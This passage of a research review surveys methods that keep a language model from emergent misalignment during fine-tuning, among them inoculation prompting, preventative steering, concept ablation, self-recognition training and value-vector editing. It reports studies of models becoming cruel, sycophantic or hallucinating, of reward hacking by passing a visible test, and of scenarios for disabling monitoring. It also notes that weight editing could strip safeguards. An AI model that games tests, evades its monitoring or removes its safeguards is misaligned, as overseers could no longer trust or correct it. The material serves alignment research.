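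Tan and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment for three datasets, including one whose answers weren't malicious but expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned models kept the narrow habit from each dataset. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model normally infers bad intent from such data and moves away from its default assistant persona, and that the prompt provides another explanation for the apparent intent.

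In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, which means satisfying a test without doing the task. They trained a base version of Qwen 2 on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, apparently because it still learned to follow instructions and write proper code. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, one prompt told the model to behave as though the user had solved the problem correctly, and replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective.

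### Why the vector has to match the trait

A less interesting explanation for these results is that a model might learn to be cruel only when whatever the researchers added is present, in which case any fixed addition would serve as a cue. Grant and colleagues tested this by adding a random vector of the same length as the "evil" one, and the model still acquired 98% of the cruelty it acquired with no defense. The figure was 95% with a vector for flattery and 97% with prompts stating random facts. Prompts asking for flattery gave erratic results, with final scores between 12.1 and 84.0.

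So an arbitrary cue doesn't protect the model. Context still plays some part, because the remaining cruelty mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt after training. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts do the reverse and bring an inoculated trait back.

The cue can work if the model already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and another, Alice, writes in capitals. They then fine-tuned it on Spanish text in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the prompts worked about as well as naming Spanish directly. "You are Alice" was a noticeably weaker substitute for naming capitals, and they couldn't explain why. Even so, it seems that naming a character can be enough to inoculate the model against the character's traits.

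In the toy case, $h$ settles at $3 - \varepsilon$ wherever it starts, so steering should remove an existing trait as well as prevent a new one. Grant and colleagues took their undefended model, which had scored 91.7, and trained it further on the same data. Compared with further undefended training, steering at a strength of 2 lowered the score by 61.0 points, and steering at a strength of 9 lowered it by 88.4. Each reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that the same strength had prevented in a fresh model.

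Inoculation prompting lowered the cruel model's score by at most 1.6 points. On a model already trained on the milder data, single prompts lowered the score by 4.8 points on average, compared with 28.2 for steering. A prompt can explain cruel text that a model would otherwise treat as unlikely, but a model that is already cruel treats such text as likely, so the prompt has little to explain.

### Measuring the push

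The push in the toy case has a counterpart in a real network. For each activation, training software computes the gradient of the loss, and the negative of the gradient is the direction in which a small change would lower the loss fastest. Grant and colleagues measured how far that direction agrees with the trait vector:

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\; v\right)$$

A positive $C$ means that training pushes the activation towards the trait. Before any fine-tuning, the average over the cruel data was 0.0122 with no defence, −0.0214 with steering and 0.0023 with inoculation prompts. The values are small because most of what the model needs to learn is unrelated to this direction. The pattern still matches the toy case, with steering reversing the push, as at a strength of 4, and the prompts nearly cancelling it, as at a strength of 2.

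The trained models' activations along $v$ differed accordingly. Compared with the original model's, they were 7.0 units lower in the steered model once the vector was removed, 5.7 units higher in the undefended model, and 2.2 units higher in the inoculated model.

To test whether the push matters or just accompanies the defence, the researchers altered it directly for one pass through the data. Forcing it to point away from the trait cut the "evil" score from 90.0 to 0.5 without any steering. When they forced it towards the trait, a model trained on harmless data scored 97.7, although its text also became much less coherent.

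In the toy case, the model learns nothing when the push is zero, but deleting the push from the real network's gradient left the score almost unchanged at 89.6. The model can evidently become cruel in other ways. Deleting the push from a steered run weakened the defence but did not remove it, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2. Deleting it from an inoculated run made no difference. Reversing the push therefore explains part of how steering works and apparently none of how inoculation prompting works.

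If a defence works by making cruel text less surprising, it should lower the loss. Inoculation prompts did lower it, from 3.703 to 3.358 per token, but steering at the default strength raised it to 3.968. Among steering strengths, the loss was lowest at 0.75, while the protection kept improving up to 9.

This looks odd until one goes back to the table, where the loss is the same at strengths of 0 and 4 and only the sign of the push differs. Grant and colleagues show that the connection is general. Since steering adds $\varepsilon v$ at every token $t$, the chain rule gives

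$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v$$

The right-hand side is the negative of the total push along $v$. The loss therefore reaches its minimum exactly where the push changes direction, and past that point the loss rises exactly when the push is away from the trait.

Reversing the push doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid the trait. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to invent facts, steering at a strength of 9 reversed the push, but the hallucination score only fell from 99.3 to 86.0. Inoculation prompting lowered it to 60.7. The measurement takes little compute, and a developer can use it before training to identify a vector that is unlikely to help, but it can't replace testing the finished model.

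### New facts and harmless data

Hallucination had looked easier to control in a 2025 follow-up to the original work on preventative steering. Teaching a model new facts may also teach it to make things up, because its earlier training gives it little basis for distinguishing a recent fact from an invented one. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 recent facts, each phrased in 20 ways. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also hallucinated more.

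Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the same vector from the finished model at run time also stopped the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%. This difference is probably the best argument for steering during training. A vector that suppresses guessing at run time also suppresses newly learned answers that resemble guesses, whereas the weights can adapt to the vector if it is applied during training.

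It's unclear why steering succeeded here and mostly failed for Grant and colleagues. The follow-up applied the vector at every layer instead of one, and its data contained true statements rather than deliberate fabrications. Either difference could be responsible.

The follow-up also tried preventative steering on medical data that caused no bad behaviour. The "evil" score stayed near zero, flattery and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. Few people would object to less flattery, but the result shows that the method changes a model's character even when the training data are harmless. Tang and colleagues test whether the method also changes which requests a model refuses.

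### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning takes the opposite approach and makes the unwanted concept unavailable during training. As *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes it, a developer fine-tunes the model once, compares its activations before and after, and breaks the difference down into component directions. Someone interprets these directions and picks out the ones that correspond to the unwanted concept. The developer then repeats the fine-tuning on the original model, removing those directions from its activations throughout training but not afterward.

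In the toy case, concept ablation would replace $h$ with a constant. The loss would no longer depend on $h$, so training would not push it in either direction. In a real network, however, setting a projection to zero also moves the activations. The original model in Grant and colleagues' experiments had an average projection of −22.9 onto the "evil" vector. Setting that to zero would move the model four times as far towards the trait as undefended training did. Concept ablation could therefore sometimes act as unintended preventative steering.

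The method's developers tested the two effects separately on two models. In one model, moving only the activations worked nearly as well as the full method. In the other, it had no benefit, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the full method's benefit. The developers don't know why the models differed.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's activations on the same response after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated the comparison in four subject areas and found that the main directions of difference had an overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random directions.

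Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad examples cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero in 2,100 samples, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had not been trained on bad examples produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The structure evidently existed before the fine-tuning, much as the persona selection model would predict. But removing it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the data, so this may be another defence that works by limiting what the model learns from training. All of the evidence comes from one model.

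*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a gentler variant, which penalizes a model for strengthening a few chosen features instead of removing them. Across six kinds of training data, it cut emergent misalignment by up to 95% without harming performance on the intended task. With longer training the misalignment came back, seemingly through features or layers that the researchers had not blocked. Grant and colleagues' deleted push also suggests, on a smaller scale, that training will use another route if one exists.

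### Teaching a model to recognize its own writing

All of these methods require someone to say in advance what the model should not become. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, instead try to strengthen the model's existing character. They showed a model a news article with two summaries, one by the model and one by Claude, and trained it to pick its own. The 2,000 training comparisons contained no instruction about good conduct.

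They then fine-tuned three models on data that cause emergent misalignment and evaluated them with four tests. One test asked about common falsehoods, and another used the open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. The other two described situations in which a model could disable its own monitoring or frame a colleague. For GPT-4.1 and the dataset of odd tastes, self-recognition training was the only preparation that improved the results on all four tests. Preparing Qwen2.5 32B with correct financial advice made it more misaligned after it later trained on risky financial advice. Self-recognition training wasn't the best preparation in every comparison, but it never made the results substantially worse.

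Self-recognition training did not stand out as a way to reverse misalignment. After GPT-4.1 had become misaligned, with an average score of 0.49 compared with the original model's 0.03, training on any of four harmless datasets lowered the score to between 0.05 and 0.08. On Qwen, self-recognition was the least effective of the four. Ordinary good examples seem to be enough to restore the original character, while preventing its loss takes something more specific.

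Tagade and colleagues think that keeping the character stable requires a firmer sense of identity. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each, and most gave many inconsistent answers and often failed to name their real developer. Most models also could no longer recognize their own summaries better than chance. On this reading, emergent misalignment is more like a model losing its original character than adopting a villain's.

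The researchers tested the idea by training models to pick summaries according to random labels. This training made misalignment worse in both open-weight models, whether it came before or after training on the harmful data. But they compared these models with models trained only on the harmful data, so the increase could come from confusion about identity or from the general effect of learning to give arbitrary answers. However, removing the system prompt that states the model's identity substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and the researchers conclude that a well-defined character also gives harmful training a target.

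### A character trait or a value?

It isn't clear whether suppressing an "evil" vector stabilizes a persona or edits a value. The vector comes from contrasting two characters, an evil assistant and a helpful one. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis in a similar way, but used hundreds of roles instead of one evil character. If the "evil" vector is seen as a difference between characters, preventative steering stops the weights from moving towards one particular bad character.

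But the judge scored the answers for attempts to harm people, manipulate them or make them suffer. These criteria nearly define low benevolence, and benevolence is one of the ten values for which Han and colleagues built vectors. Han and colleagues also produced some of their vectors by telling a model what to be like. If the researchers who used this judge had swapped the two averages and called the result "benevolence", their work would count as editing value concepts, even though the arithmetic would be the same.

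A vector for a whole character should affect several traits at once, so side effects might help distinguish it from a vector for a single value. At a strength of 5, the "evil" vector partly protected against flattery, cutting its score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the flattery vector only cut the "evil" score from 91.7 to 81.4. This fits a vector for a broadly bad character, but it also fits a vector for a single value, because flattery can be a form of manipulation.

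The experiment with odd tastes is better evidence that character is involved. A liking for out-of-tune recorders harms nobody, so it is hard to name a value the model could have unlearned from it. It is easier to imagine the model inferring what kind of person would say such things. Self-recognition training also supports this, because it reduced misalignment without teaching the model anything about how to treat people.

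On the other hand, steering a model towards a value can repair some of the damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B was trained on risky financial advice and then gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering it towards honesty, with a vector from the model before that training, reduced this to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the variant of steering. The steered model still gave misaligned answers even though it did better than the original model on a separate test of honesty, so dishonesty was only part of what the training had changed.

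Nadaf's directions come closest to measuring character alone, because the text is the same and only the speaker differs. But the two speakers differ in how much they care about danger, which most people would call a value. If characters consist largely of what they care about, no choice of examples will completely separate character from values.

Stabilizing the Assistant was attractive because it would preserve good traits that nobody had thought to name. Preventative steering, inoculation prompting and concept ablation lose this advantage because each protects only against a trait that someone has identified beforehand. Wichers and colleagues count this among the limits of their method. A developer who uses any of these methods needs a list of things the model should not value, which is much the same list they would need to start editing value concepts.

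## The case for editing value concepts directly

A developer who has to list values anyway might prefer to edit those values directly. People who favour this strategy see a model's character as an indirect way to control what it does. In their view, a model behaves well or badly because of its goals, and someone with good enough tools could find those goals inside the network and change them. The most ambitious proposal is to replace a model's goal outright. Current experiments are more modest: researchers add a vector for a value and check whether the model's answers and choices change.

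### Just retarget the search

John Wentworth noticed that people often proposed a complicated scheme for aligning AI, then added that it would work much better with great interpretability tools, which read a network's internal computations. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) argued that anyone with such tools could skip the scheme. They could find the model's internal concept of whatever they wanted it to pursue and the internal process that searches for plans, then rewire that process to search for plans that achieve the concept.

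This would only work if two assumptions hold. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Alignment Targets and The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that the closer a model's concepts are to human ones, the easier the model is to align. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes the opposite extreme, in which nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the system's own, so the search would have no suitable target.

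The other assumption is that a capable model contains a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search*, defines such a process as one that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan for it. For example, a route planner can find a way from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding routes to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with a different destination. Such a planner has to store its current goal somewhere, and an engineer who could write to that location could choose the goal.

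Wentworth expects training to produce a general planner because training tends to find compact solutions. A network that meets many kinds of problem can encode one planner with fewer parameters than a separate routine for each. The evidence is mostly an analogy with people. Wentworth describes a colleague who, within a couple of years, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates, without years of practice at each task.

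The original post does not discuss personas, but if its assumptions are right, a model's character should matter much less. Suppose a model plans every reply with one search process aimed at the user's long-term welfare. If a user asked it to play a ghost, it would still choose, from the things a ghost might say, whatever served the user best, so nobody would need to keep it near the Assistant persona.

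The case for retargeting a model's goals depends on whether the model has goals apart from those of the characters it plays, which Marks and colleagues left open. On the operating-system view, each character brings its own goals, so there may be no lasting goal to replace. Retargeting makes most sense on the "shoggoth" view, in which the model has its own goals behind the Assistant persona. In that case, stabilizing the Assistant would leave those underlying goals unchanged.

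Wentworth mainly claims that retargeting eliminates the inner alignment problem, the risk that a model trained towards one goal ends up pursuing another. It leaves the outer alignment problem, which is choosing a goal worth pursuing. Wentworth also doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Developers would probably also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still partly formed, because the model might become dangerous if they waited.

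### Is there one search to retarget?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Wentworth's post, agreed that the idea was a useful baseline but thought the models that matter probably wouldn't contain a retargetable search. He considered the idea that they would a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported only by weak arguments. Efficiency also counts against it. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so the result would depend mostly on how those plans were generated. For example, if all ten plans came from a habit of flattering people, a search for the kindest plan would still select flattery.

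Wentworth replied that efficient search usually relies on heuristics rather than on generating complete plans and discarding most of them, and that there are general ways to produce heuristics. In a maze, for instance, one can produce a heuristic by ignoring the walls. The solution is then a straight line, and its length helps show which corridors to try once the walls are back. This works for many starting points and destinations. Wentworth thinks heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal, because limits such as time and money apply whatever someone is trying to do. A retargeted model could therefore keep most of its heuristics.

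Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different systems. Shah had mainly pictured a model that is itself one big search with a fixed goal, where training would strongly favor shortcuts specific to that goal. Wentworth had in mind a model that repeatedly calls a search process to solve smaller problems, and he proposed replacing only the goal of the outermost call. Shah accepted that this design was plausible and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he still expected real systems to rely more on specialized skills, with search in a minor role.

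Another commenter, Mark Xu, illustrated the problem of specialized skills with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish does search, but much of its strength comes from heuristics for judging who is likely to win and from tables of solved endgames. If someone retargeted it to have as many pawns as possible, most of those heuristics and tables would be useless. A model retargeted to human values might similarly lose to unmodified rivals. Wentworth answered that such specialized systems wouldn't be the general ones that pose most of the risk. Someone else in the discussion expected developers to be able to retarget all the relevant systems, in which case pursuing human values inefficiently would be good enough. Whether that holds depends on how competitive AI development will be, which interpretability tools can't determine.

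Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether the method would work on an adult human, given complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it basically would, but that the result would be very unlike a normal person, since most people seem to act from stored habits most of the time. Habits may limit the method in language models too. When Qwen promised to stay with an isolated user forever, it may well have been giving a familiar response to loneliness without planning anything. If so, retargeting a search process would not have changed the reply.

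Shah's other reason for preferring different uses of interpretability was that they still work with poor tools. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, a tool that only reveals which neurons are active could let one system point out that the other is thinking about synthesizing pathogens. Retargeting can't be done partially, because an engineer who has found the concept but not the search can't make the edit. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these points. Activation capping supports Shah's argument, since Lu and colleagues used it to more than halve harmful answers with an axis they consider an imperfect description of the Assistant.

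### What a value concept refers to

Even with excellent tools, someone would have to decide which concept to use. "Human values" could mean what people ordinarily mean by the phrase, which a model can learn from text, or what people would endorse after very long reflection, which nobody has examples of. Wentworth expects that developers would have to compose a target from several of the model's concepts instead of using an existing one, and guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". But the user in this report's opening example intended to cut everyone off, so an accurate concept of user intention might have made things worse.

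A model also learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires. Its concept of concern for the user might separate kind replies from cruel ones in everyday conversation but leave open whether concern includes opposing what the user says they want. A model that pursued this concept would probably behave well at first. As it learned finer distinctions, it would have to extend the concept in one of several ways, and its developers would not have chosen which.

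*What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* replies in part that even if human values are not natural abstractions, they may be built out of things that are. That would narrow down what a value concept could be and make it easier to find. Pain and promises, for instance, might have fairly definite boundaries even if welfare doesn't. But someone looking for the concept would still have to decide how much weight to give to a promise that causes pain.

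Finding a value concept such as kindness in a language model wouldn't show that the model cares about it. A con artist needs to understand kindness well, and a model can understand it well too, whatever its aims are, if it has any.

### Finding a value without its usual surroundings

The experiments on current models skip the search process and look only for value concepts. Most take their list of values from Schwartz's theory, which holds that people everywhere recognize the same basic values but rank them differently. The theory arranges these values in a circle, where neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict.

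Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem of reference in practice in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express the value of security. The positive examples kept mentioning online, digital and financial matters, while the negative ones were about society and policies. Only three words were among the 25 most frequent in both sets. A direction extracted from these texts would partly represent computer security.

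The ConVA method controls for context by building its examples in pairs. GPT-4o writes varied texts that express a value, then rewrites each one so that the characters act on the opposite value, while keeping the setting, pronouns and sentence structure as close as possible to the original. For the value of security, the two sets shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, including "family" and "financial". "Safe" and "peace" were among the words found only in the positive set, and "freely" and "unpredictability" were among those found only in the negative set. About 100 pairs per value were enough.

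This removes the computers, but the vector's meaning still depends on the contrast. It represents security as opposed to freedom and unpredictability, which is narrower than security as opposed to indifference. The researchers also found that, in Llama 3 8B, the achievement vector made "perseverance" more likely, while the benevolence vector made "volunteer", several of its variants and fragments of programming code more likely. Volunteering is benevolent, but it has little to do with what the lonely user needed.

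### When to push, and how hard

ConVA trains a probe on the paired texts at each layer. For an activation $e$, the probe estimates the probability that the text expresses the value:

$$P(e) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot e + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The value vector is $w$ scaled to length 1, $v = w / \lVert w \rVert$.

To decide when to intervene, ConVA uses a gate, a separate language model that scores whether the user's request has anything to do with values. If the score is too low, ConVA leaves the model alone. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that raises the probe's estimate to a chosen level $P_0$. Adding $\varepsilon v$ to the activation raises $w \cdot e$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert$, so the required strength is

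$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - w \cdot e - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

whenever the estimate is below $P_0$, and zero otherwise.

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -8$, as in the earlier examples, so that $\lVert w \rVert = 5$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. An activation of (1, 1) gives $w \cdot e + b = -1$, so the probe gives a 27% probability that the text expresses the value. Reaching 90% requires $w \cdot e + b = 2.2$. The strength is therefore $3.2 / 5 = 0.64$, and the new activation is about (1.38, 1.51).

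This is the same operation as activation capping. The probe's estimate depends only on the projection of the activation onto $v$, so requiring an estimate of at least 90% is the same as setting a minimum for the projection, which is about 2.04 here. The activation's projection was 1.4, so ConVA added 0.64. Apart from the gate, ConVA differs from the main method for stabilizing a persona only in which direction it uses and how it sets the minimum.

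ConVA applies the correction at every token and in every layer where the probe is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, where steering tended to make the text less fluent.

### How well ConVA works

Jin and colleagues tested ten values with 100 questions each. Each question described a situation in which the model had to choose between an action that fitted the value and one that didn't. GPT-4o judged whether the answer put the value first. On Llama 2 7B, the researchers report an average relative improvement of 29.6%, and at least 97% of the answers were fluent for every value.

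Three human raters judged ConVA successful in 79% to 87% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% for asking the model to play someone with the value and 47% to 52% for adding a difference of means at a fixed strength. The fixed-strength method also made about one in seven answers disfluent. ConVA also had the highest success rate for most values in larger and newer models, including versions of Qwen 2.5 with up to 72 billion parameters.

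ConVA relies on its gate to preserve the model's general accuracy. On four MMLU subjects, Llama 2 scored 0.476 without any intervention, 0.455 with ConVA, and 0.272 with ConVA but no gate, which is barely better than guessing on questions with four options. The researchers chose the four subjects as unrelated to values, yet they included jurisprudence and business ethics. That may be fair for exam questions, but a gate that treats business ethics as unrelated to values could easily miss a real request for business advice where someone might get hurt.

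Jin and colleagues told the model to play someone who violated a particular value, then used ConVA to strengthen that value. The method succeeded about as often as it did without the role-play instruction, which is consistent with value edits working whatever character the model is playing. But this was a fairly easy test, because the prompt described a character who lacked one value and the vector restored exactly that value. A character that emerges over a long, emotional conversation could differ from the Assistant in many other ways.

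ConVA and the methods the researchers compared it with were all less successful with power than with other values. ConVA also handles only one value at a time. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found it hard to make a model follow several values with specified weights, as most real decisions require.

### From the idea of a value to a choice

ConVA's examples describe people acting on a value, so its vectors might capture typical actions more than the value itself. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) started from the abstract idea of a value instead. They chose ten values, including equality, curiosity, courage and rest, and studied them in six open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

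For each value, the researchers collected 400 general statements about it and 400 unrelated sentences, with a short explanation of each. GPT-4o scored every word of the explanations from 0 to 6 for how strongly it brought the value to mind. The researchers trained linear probes to predict those scores from the model's activations and kept the one from the layer with the best predictions, usually near the middle of the network.

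The probes were trained only on abstract discussion, but they also responded to stories. For example, a story about children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it should activate the curiosity probe even without the word "curiosity". In all six models, probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about other values, whether the texts were abstract explanations, stories, or written reasoning behind decisions.

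Zhang and colleagues then steered the model with each probe's direction. They gave it a situation with two possible actions, one of which fitted the value, and measured the probability that it would choose that action. Adding the direction raised the probability and subtracting it lowered it. Steering also changed whether the model classified a story as relevant to the value, but had no noticeable effect on how it classified abstract explanations.

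The researchers suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors that steering can't easily shift. They partly acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract texts, since it is obvious when a paragraph is about equality. The researchers had removed such cases from the stories and decisions. A fair comparison would need abstract texts that leave the model undecided.

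The same selection limits what the successful results mean for safety, because steering changed choices that were already close to even. Developers would mostly want to change decisions in which a model strongly favours the wrong option, and Zhang and colleagues found that steering has little effect when a model favours one option that strongly. They also found that steering stops working if it is too strong.

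### Steering compared with preference training

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared value vectors with two more familiar ways of changing a model, instructions in the prompt and further training. They wanted the model to give advice that fits the person asking. They took value profiles from a survey of 959 people in the United States, selected 152 that differed as much as possible, and wrote 1,501 situations in which two values conflict. Such conflicts seem common. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real users, a quarter of the requests for personal advice contained one.

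Their system uses a refined version of Schwartz's theory with 19 values. It multiplies each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the question, which a language model scores as 0, 0.5 or 1, and keeps the two values with the highest products. For example, the system will ignore tradition if the question is about fixing a bicycle, even if the user cares a great deal about tradition.

The researchers then promoted the two values in Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. They named the values in a prompt, added the values' vectors to the model's activations, and used preference training, which shows a model pairs of replies and adjusts it to make the better one more likely. For each value, the better reply was the one that expressed it, and the training changed only a small set of weights added for that value.

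A judging model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values. The first column of the table shows how well those ratings matched the user's own ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The second column shows how well the reasoning supported the advice, from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the user's values | Logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 |
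| Prompt with the user's full profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Value vectors | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Preference training | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Value vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Preference training and prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

On their own, the value vectors did slightly worse than naming the values in the prompt, and the advice was less logical. This is a much weaker result than ConVA's, although the two studies differ in models, prompts and measures, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a simpler form of steering. Combining the vectors with a prompt did improve on the prompt alone, but preference training added more and harmed the reasoning less. These results give a developer who can train the model little reason to prefer vectors.

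All the methods struggled most with users who cared most about self-enhancement, the part of the circle containing power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, helpful defaults, which would also explain why Jin and colleagues had trouble with power. It's mildly reassuring that power is hard to strengthen, but it also means that a value edit has to work against the Assistant's existing character, so the edit is less independent of persona than its supporters would like.

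Readers may not notice much difference between personalized replies and ordinary ones. People gave replies produced with a prompt of selected values an average score of 4.62 out of 6 for the targeted values, compared with 4.44 for replies without personalization. The researchers did not test value vectors this way.

### Do value vectors respect the relations between values?

If a vector captures a value, it should relate correctly to the vectors for other values. For example, strengthening benevolence should also strengthen universalism and weaken power. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Steering Geometry* with about 26,000 examples covering 20 values.

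Twenty values spaced evenly on a circle are 18 degrees apart. Schwartz's theory then predicts that the similarity between two vectors follows the cosine of the angle between their values. It should be 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one to remove what they had in common, then correlated the similarities between the resulting vectors with the predictions.

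The result depended heavily on the method used to make the vectors. For the pre-trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, the ordinary difference of means gave a correlation of 0.46, and a variant that used a sparse autoencoder gave 0.51. Methods that adjust a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely gave correlations between 0.03 and 0.12, lower than the 0.22 for the model's unprocessed activations, even though their vectors steered towards the target value about as well as those from the first two methods.

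The difference also showed up in behaviour. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value in turn and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the others. They corrected for vectors that affected everything and for values that were easy to influence. Vectors that matched the circle well tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. The directly optimized vectors affected other values much less predictably, which a developer who tested only the target value would not have noticed.

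This gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, since nobody had told the model about the circle. But the agreement is only moderate, and some of it could come from the examples. Texts about benevolence and universalism probably describe similar situations, so the vectors for these values might be similar even if the model did not represent how the values are related. The broad pattern remained after the researchers paraphrased every example. This makes shared wording an unlikely explanation but does not rule out shared subjects.

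The relations were weaker in the post-trained version of Qwen, where the correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.24 for the difference of means and from 0.51 to 0.33 for the variant. This is a problem for editing values in chat models, since they have had this training. Jin and colleagues noticed something similar in Llama 2, where the vectors for security and self-direction were fairly close together even though people tend to trade one off against the other. They don't mention subtracting the average vector, so part of that similarity may come from what all value vectors share.

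Matching the theory's circle of values perfectly would not make a model safe. The theory describes what people care about, including power, without ranking those values as better or worse. A vector that matches the theory well gives developers more predictable control, but they still have to decide whether to strengthen or weaken that value.

### From vectors to weights

Value vectors have the same practical drawback as activation capping, in that something has to alter the activations at every token. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, avoid this by converting a steering vector into a permanent change to the weights. Their method looks at each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, and at each neuron. If $W$ is the matrix that produces such a component's output, the edited matrix is

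$$W' = W + \lambda\, \hat{v}\, \hat{k}^{\top}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, so the edit can change the output only along that direction. The vector $\hat{k}$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and the method chooses it to match the inputs for which the component already affects the output along that direction. The number $\lambda$ is positive if the component usually pushes towards $\hat{v}$, negative if it usually pushes away, and zero if it does little of either. The edit therefore amplifies the parts of the network that already promote the property and weakens those that oppose it, without further training.

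At equal performance on unrelated tasks, the edited models beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests and 9.8% on preferring true answers. Sun and colleagues did not try Schwartz's values, but the formula does not depend on what the vector represents, so one of those values, benevolence, would be straightforward to try. They point out that someone could just as easily use the method to remove a model's safeguards.

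### A value vector is not a goal

None of these edits to activations or weights does what Wentworth proposed. Suppose a model compares several plans and chooses the plan $p$ with the highest score $U(p)$. Retargeting would replace $U$, and every later decision would follow from the new scoring function. Adding a value vector only shifts the model's activations. That might change how the model describes the plans, which ones it generates, or even how it scores them, but it doesn't remove the old $U$.

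A model that aims to keep people talking could still have that aim after someone adds a benevolence vector. Its replies would become warmer, and a lonely user would probably talk to it for longer. Someone who read only the transcript might think the edit had worked.

One could test whether a model has the goal of helping or only a stronger tendency to produce benevolent-sounding text by changing the circumstances. Suppose comforting a user usually helps them, but in one conversation it is keeping them from calling a doctor. A model with the goal of helping would stop comforting the user and try something else, while a model with only the tendency might comfort them more. The test would be more convincing over a long task with several obstacles, where the model had to keep finding new ways to help.

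In the experiments on value vectors, Jin and colleagues judged single answers, Zhang and colleagues measured choices between two options, as did Abootorabi and colleagues, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh rated the values expressed in a piece of advice. Their results are good evidence that models represent values and that these representations affect what they write and choose. The results don't show that a model has a goal, that a value vector forms part of it, or that an edited model would keep pursuing the value when doing so became difficult. A model that had only learned which option sounds kinder could have produced the same results.

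## Whether value directions keep their meaning and effect across personas

Researchers extracted most of these value vectors from models that hadn't been asked to play a character. If a vector loses its meaning or effect once the model is playing a ghost, or has become a lonely user's devoted companion, then value editing can supplement persona stabilization but not replace it. If the vector keeps both, one edit could protect users whatever character the model plays, and there would be much less reason to keep the model near the Assistant persona.

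### Extracting one trait under several characters

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, compares vectors for the same trait extracted while the model is prompted to play different characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended materially on the character. The differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and characters, which suggests that they weren't just noise. They also corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and in how well probes worked. The researchers warn that probes and steering vectors may work less well as a model moves away from the Assistant, which is when developers most need them.

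A trait vector can change only if the character affects assertive and unassertive replies differently. If playing a ghost added the same "ghost" vector $p$ to every activation, the difference of means would remove it, since $(A + p) - (B + p) = A - B$.

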